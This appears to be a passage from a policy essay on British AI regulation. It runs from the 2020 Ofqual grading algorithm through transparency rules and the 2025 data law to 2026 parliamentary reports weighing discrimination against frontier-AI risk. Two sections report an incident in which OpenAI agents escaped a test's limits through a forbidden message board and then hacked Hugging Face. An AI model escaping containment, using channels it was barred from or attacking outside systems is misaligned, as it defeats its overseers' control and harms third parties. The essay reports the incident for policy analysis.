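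Ofqual lacked early outside scrutiny. On 7 July the Commons education committee asked it to publish the model immediately, but Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, noted that details came out only on results day, 13 August. Critics then quickly found weaknesses. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*, George Constantinides, an engineer at Imperial College London, objected to the adjustment for GCSE results. He thought it would penalise schools that are good at narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger pupils. If such a school takes in a weaker class, the formula cuts its grades by the amount the national pattern implies, even though the school's record suggests that the class will catch up.

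Constantinides also thought Ofqual had overstated the model's accuracy. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. That assumes teachers would have ranked everyone correctly. Ofqual's headline finding was that in 51 of 55 subjects, leaving out the smallest entries, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade, but an error of one grade is enough to lose a pupil a university place.

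Five weeks of criticism of this kind might have led Ofqual to change the model or ministers to reconsider the policy. The network's proposals would have helped most if the assessment had been public and somebody had been able to act on it. The network did call for algorithms to be "open to public scrutiny", and the regulator it proposed might have been able to act on the assessment.

The network's proposed regulator might have lacked jurisdiction, though. Ofqual's model used averages and tables of past results, not machine learning, so a law confined to artificial intelligence could easily have missed it. It was also unclear which law Ofqual had broken. The Equality Act, which the regulator would have enforced, does not protect people on grounds of social class or the number of pupils in their class. Within days, *Algorithms and Equality* (Thomas, 2020) called for new protection for people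 disadvantaged by their socio-economic background and for accountability for harms to whole groups, neither of which is among the ten recommendations.

The network is not known to have made a statement on the affair. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020), published on 18 August by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Patel worked, was more sympathetic to the method than the headlines were. Jones and Safak thought that an algorithm could in principle have been an effective way to standardise grades on such a scale, and called for a more transparent, accountable and inclusive process.

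Taylor blamed the human decision to award grades, in line with earlier years, to people who had sat no exam, rather than the algorithm's design. He told MPs that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, and noted that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had built similar models and withdrawn them too. He had an obvious interest in making this argument, but he accepted a share of the blame, and simple arithmetic supports his point. If teachers submit five As and the national total allows for three, two pupils will lose an A under any formula, and a better one would only choose them more fairly.

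This makes the affair an awkward example for the network, whose founders worried mainly about developers who fail to notice whom a system will hurt. Ofqual had noticed several of the problems and went ahead anyway. Ofqual's chair already knew the subject, as his remark at the launch about unequal power over fairness shows, but no evidence links the launch to any choice Ofqual made.

### A public register and a private member's bill

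The most direct response to such cases has been the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe what an algorithmic tool does and why they use it. The government published it in November 2021, a year after the CDEI recommended compulsory disclosure. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, cites the grading affair as one reason such a standard is needed. The standard covers algorithmic tools in general, so the question of whether a statistical formula counts as AI does not arise.

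At first the standard was voluntary, but in February 2024 ministers announced that departments would have to use it. The government published its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) that December. Departments were slow to comply. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, counted only 59 systems on the register after the rule changed. Officials had published more than 70 records by May 2025, including one for a tool that selects garages for inspection by estimating the risk that they are breaking the rules on MOTs, the annual vehicle test (Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). By spring 2026 there were 125 records.

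The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as within scope in March that year. Because departments identify the tools themselves, this claim is hard to check from outside. It also excludes arm's-length bodies, the public organisations that work at some distance from ministers, and the Cabinet Office classifies Ofqual as one of these. The rule covers many such bodies, but a modern equivalent of the grading formula could be missing from the register without contradicting the government's claim.

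The register meets part of the network's recommendation on informing citizens. Journalists and campaigners can use it to look up a tool and ask questions about it, but a person whose application has just failed gets no letter, explanation of her case or advice on what would change the result.

Lord Clement-Jones sought stronger legal duties through his Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, which would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment and adopt transparency standards. It was due for its third reading in the Lords on 7 February 2025, as UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025) records, but there is no sign that it became law. Of the proposals to reach Parliament, it comes closest to the network's recommendation on impact assessments, although it left out private companies.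 Clement-Jones attended the launch, but impact assessments had several earlier sources, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

Britain still has no general duty to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Data protection law requires a narrower assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups protected by equality law. Both duties existed when the A-level algorithm was used in 2020.

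### The 2025 Act and Gardner's speech

In one respect the law has since moved away from what the network wanted. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, used to allow organisations to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement only in a few situations, such as where the person had consented or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that clause 80 of the bill would remove the old protection except where a decision used "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate other decisions if they give people information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

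The industry body techUK supported the change. Its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) described the change as a risk-based approach and expected automation to bring wider economic benefits. This view has some merit, because many automated decisions are routine, and someone whose loan is approved in seconds has little need for a human reviewer.

Critics in both Houses objected that the safeguards relied on the people affected to assert their own rights. Lord Holmes summed up the clause as "It's over to you, pal" and asked how people could assert their rights without knowing that an automated system had been involved. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, an MP similarly argued that many people would not complain because they lacked knowledge or confidence, or felt intimidated. The duty to give information partly addresses Holmes's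 concern, provided organisations obey it and people understand what they receive.

Gardner took the government's side. On 7 May 2025 she told the Commons that Article 22 was "close to my heart" and that she found some of the safeguards that amendments 41 to 46 would have added to the clause very welcome. But she thought they resembled secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and concluded that the bill "works better as it stands" (Parallel Parliament).

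Calling this a change of principle would be unfair, because detailed duties often belong in secondary legislation, which ministers can update more easily. Gardner had worked with regulators and knew how such rules operate. She was also a new MP in the governing party, and joked that even mentioning the amendments would give her whip, who enforces party discipline, a heart attack. But the network had asked for mandatory duties, and postponing the detail lets ministers decide whether to introduce them at all.

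Neither the old rule nor the new one clearly covers the grading formula. Both apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and in August 2020 the ICO reported Ofqual's view that no automated decision-making had taken place because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers ranked the pupils but did not decide which grade each rank would receive. The safeguards would not apply if a court accepted Ofqual's view. If the court rejected it, the 2025 Act would probably be more permissive than the old rule, since GCSE results and school records are not special category data.

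### Whether existing law acts in time

The network and the government therefore disagree about timing as well as about institutions. Ministers hold that existing regulators can deal with a harmful system by enforcing existing law. The network replies that people learn of the harm too late, if at all, so checks must come first. Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, adds that public authorities are unsure how rules written for human officials apply to automated decisions.

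The events of 2020 support the network's argument about speed, since neither a court nor a regulator stopped the grades before pupils received them. But the case was unusual because pupils across the country got their results on the same morning, and each had a teacher who knew what grade to expect. The harm was therefore visible at once, and the protest was large enough to make ministers act within days. Someone refused a benefit or a job interview by software has no teacher's grade to compare the decision with and no large group to protest with.

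A proper test would be to collect the known cases of harmful algorithms in British public services and record when each system began to harm people, who discovered it, and how long a remedy took. If auditors and regulators usually found the fault before many people had suffered, the case for compulsory assessments would be weaker. If journalists and claimants found most of the faults, years later, the government's position would be hard to defend.

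The transparency register could supply some of the evidence if every record gave the date the tool went into use, because a record published after that date cannot prevent early harm. Organisations could also report how many people they inform under the 2025 Act, how many of those people contest the decision, and how many decisions change as a result. A low number of challenges could mean that the decisions were good or that people did not know how to object. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to re-examine a random sample of uncontested decisions.

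## Discrimination and rights, or the dangers of frontier AI

Ofqual's formula was simple enough for a patient teacher to work through by hand, and a program that ranks CVs does only one job. From 2023, British ministers gave much more of their attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They feared that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power network, or that its developers might lose control of it. Algorithmic bias was still a concern, but it became much less prominent.

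### Bletchley Park and the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, though no law required them to.

The government defined AI safety broadly enough to include discrimination. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), gives the official definition as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. One of the summit's discussions covered bias, along with crime and elections, but only in connection with frontier models. An ordinary hiring program was therefore outside the summit's scope, even if it wrongly rejected many people.

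More than 100 campaign groups, unions and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. They complained that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while the companies building frontier models helped to shape the rules. Their examples resembled the network's and included losing a job because of an algorithm and being unfairly profiled for a loan. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day when she asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man if a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

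Some critics thought the government was too worried. A technology think tank objected to the summit's focus on existential risk, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that ministers had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, as SCL reported. The peers wanted more action on near-term risks to security and society, but also more help for the industry. They warned of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them.

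That worry has returned since Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit as one of Sunak's representatives, accepted a global lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic. He intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The appointment gives campaigners a reason to keep asking whether companies set the summit's agenda, though it came nearly three years later and is not evidence that they did.

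Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit and promised it would examine the full range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers announced it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

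Kyle maintained, with some justification, that the institute's work would not change. Its first published test results, from May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and how easily a model's safeguards could be bypassed, but not bias. Even so, the government had dropped an explicit promise. Kanishka Narayan, speaking as AI minister, told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The equality regulator has nothing comparable for testing hiring software.

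### The case for starting with frontier models

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In the same House of Commons letter, Onwurah asked Narayan what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

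Probably no British regulator could have prevented the incident. Regulation at the point of use would not have covered these agents, because OpenAI was still testing them and no bank, hospital or employer had deployed them. The criminal law on hacking generally applies only when a person meant to access a computer without permission. A data protection regulator could investigate afterwards if personal data leaked, but no public body was responsible for inspecting the test beforehand.

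The network's 2019 proposal would probably have missed the incident as well, because it would have controlled the deployment of AI. The comparison with medicines is stronger here than in its original form. A drug company needs the medicines regulator's approval before it gives an experimental drug to volunteers, so regulation covers dangerous trials as well as dangerous products.

Frontier harms can also be harder to undo. A biased hiring tool can wrong thousands of people, but an employer can switch it off and a tribunal can compensate them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no authority can recall the copies. Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee also cites MI5's director general,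 Ken McCallum, on rogue actors' interest in using AI to plan attacks and make biological weapons.

The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) recounts that the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later it published the first in a planned series of reports, which identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

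At present, AISI cannot demand access to a model, and developers need not supply evidence of safety before release, have their claims independently verified, or report serious incidents. The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment, so if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company decides. The MPs also found too little government control over how companies train, contain and internally use their models, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate routes to redress. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

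The MPs argue that safety will help the economy, because people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Gardner similarly claims that regulation can encourage innovation. The MPs cite OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. These estimates cover the possible gains from using AI, but do not cover how much of those gains depends on trust or how much new rules would add to them.

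There are two serious objections to putting frontier AI first. First, nobody knows how much the models increase the danger of biological or chemical attacks, because making such weapons involves practical difficulties that advice from a computer does not remove. The International AI Safety Report considers this uncertainty substantial, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. Second, most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law might not reach the people making the important decisions. Parliament could impose conditions on companies that sell in the UK, but this would do little about a model that anyone can download.

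### The case for starting with rights

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, came from a much longer inquiry. The committee of MPs and peers began it in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before publishing the report on 14 September 2026. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, facial recognition in public places, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls.

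These harms are already happening, which is the main reason to deal with them first. The committee also disputes that they are small or slow. Organisations use AI so widely, and it works so quickly, that a fault can harm a great many people before anyone notices.

If monitoring software wrongly marks a warehouse worker as idle, she may receive a warning without knowing that software prompted it. If she finds out, her manager may be unable to explain the score because another company built the system. That company's contract may pass liability to her employer. She could complain about discrimination to one regulator and about her data to another, but neither is responsible for the whole problem. If she gives up, nobody records that the software was wrong.

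The committee found weaknesses at each of these steps. People often do not know that AI affects them, the systems are opaque, and no single body coordinates the regulators. UK law mostly applies when someone deploys a system, so responsibility falls on users. The committee thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to users, who often have less power and money and are less able to spot risks.

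The committee's most important addition to the network's argument is its proposal to give everyone in the AI supply chain a duty of due diligence, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk. In 2019 a public body might commission a program for one task and know roughly how it worked. In 2026 a small employer may buy a hiring tool from a firm that built it on another company's general-purpose model. The employer cannot inspect the training data, so making it solely responsible for bias would achieve little. But the model's developer does not know what job the employer is advertising or who is likely to apply. The proposal is sensible, though companies will argue about where one role ends and another begins.

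High-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. A single statutory regulator would take complaints, monitor harm, set codes of practice and punish breaches. A new AI bill would provide the legal basis for its work and require organisations to state when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations.

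The committee also wants stronger protection against automated decisions than the 2025 Act provides. It does not accept that human involvement is meaningful just because a person is somewhere in the process. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it provides little protection. Gardner had preferred to leave extra safeguards out of the Act.

Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, argued in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. If he is right, Britain has an opportunity to lead but no proven regime to copy. The committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for the duties on companies, but Sobel evidently does not regard that law as adequate.

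### How the proposals compare

| Subject | The network, 2019 | Human rights committee, 2026 | Business committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in advance | Approval as for medicines, and impact assessments | Prior approval for high-risk systems, and due diligence | Evidence of safety before release, verified independently |
| Public oversight | An AI regulator that audits and fines | One AI regulator that monitors and punishes | Powers to gain access to models and halt deployment |
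| Main target | Organisations using AI | The whole supply chain | Developers of frontier AI |
| Liability | Less for companies with a fairness certificate | Less freedom for developers to pass it on | Better liability rules and redress |
| Outright bans | None | Some uses, and very powerful AI that could escape control | Criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm |

Neither committee mentions Women Leading in AI in its report's summary, though few outside groups would be expected there. The human rights committee's proposals for a regulator and disclosure duties are close to what the network wanted, and its proposal for prior approval resembles the medicines model, but all three ideas were common by 2026.

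Bartoletti, Gardner and Patel appear to have said little in public about catastrophic risk, but campaigning about other dangers does not mean they think frontier risks are imaginary. Their preference for checks before deployment would also be compatible with the business committee's proposals.

The two committees do not fit neatly into opposing camps. The business committee wants a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies, and a duty on developers to prevent harm. The human rights committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by evading human control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that the committee's witnesses included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control superintelligence.

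That prohibition would be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents had already escaped the limits of a test when the committee published its report, so a strict reading might ban products that companies now sell, but a loose one might ban nothing until it was too late. The committee would consult the public on the details, but someone would still have to decide how much ability to escape is too much and how to measure it.

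Both committees want binding law, oversight independent of the companies, and checks before release, but the checks involve two different kinds of work. AISI can test a model itself to find out whether it can break into a computer network, and the answer matters wherever people use the model. To find out whether a hiring tool discriminates against women, someone has to test it with realistic applications for particular jobs, and again when the employer or the software changes. A law limited to frontier AI would miss a discriminatory tool built on an old, cheap model, while one that covered only decisions about people would miss an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

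They would also need ways to enforce the rules once a system is in use. In a December 2025 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed pointed out that existing regulators can audit a service when people provide it, but have no equivalent when an AI tool does. This problem applies to a chatbot giving bad medical advice as much as to a frontier model, and neither committee's list of priorities solves it.

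### The October clause and the wait for a treaty

The government acted first on security. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced plans to use frontier AI in the state's cyber defences and to create a specialist team for major incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which ministers issued jointly with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, presented the measures as protection from increasingly powerful AI. The opening examples in Narayan's statement were fraud, blackmail using fake nude images, and cyber-attacks. They did not include discrimination, but fake nudes are also a major concern of the human rights committee, so security and rights overlap here.

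A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Both may be right, because ministers can take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, on which ministers plan to consult the industry.

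The clause partly addresses the frontier-safety case. It could give officials access that AISI now has to request, though it is unclear how Britain would compel a foreign developer that refused. The business committee, which had said it would examine the bill's new protections, concluded a month after the amendment that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Because the power is aimed at cyber incidents, it would not change the warehouse worker's situation.

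In December 2026 the government still preferred to seek international agreement before passing a domestic AI law. This is reasonable for frontier models, since most of the developers are abroad and a dangerous model can cross borders in minutes. Britain will also hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the business committee is collecting evidence on using it to secure a global convention.

The same reasoning is much weaker for discrimination. When a British employer uses software to reject a British applicant, Parliament can regulate the decision without agreement from the US or China. The UK has signed one relevant treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, but has not ratified it. Ministers who say they want international agreement first could start with this convention. The human rights committee wants the new bill to give it full effect.

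### Deciding which harms come first

Part of the dispute is factual, and researchers can test it. They could ask people without specialist training to attempt harmless versions of the steps in a biological attack, some with a frontier model and some with only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. They could also measure how often AI agents escape controlled tests as the models improve. If the models made little difference and escapes stayed rare and minor, the case for putting frontier AI first would be weaker. Random audits of AI-assisted decisions in hiring, policing and benefits would measure the harm from discrimination and rights violations.

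Even with good figures, we would have to make a choice about values. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people. On average that is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to one. We are unlikely to find out by experiment which estimate is closer, and with either one we would still have to decide how to weigh those deaths against 50,000 people unfairly losing a chance of a job every year. People who care most about avoiding disaster will rank these harms differently from people who care most about stopping injustice they can already see.

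Ministers only need to rank discrimination against frontier risks where the two compete for the same resources. They compete for AISI's staff and time in Parliament, but need not compete for the equality regulator's budget. A duty to tell job applicants about automated screening would take no specialists away from testing models for dangerous abilities. The government could publish what it spends on each kind of risk and what officials would have to give up to do more. That would show whether resources that could have gone to tackling bias went to frontier safety instead, or whether ministers simply chose not to act on bias.
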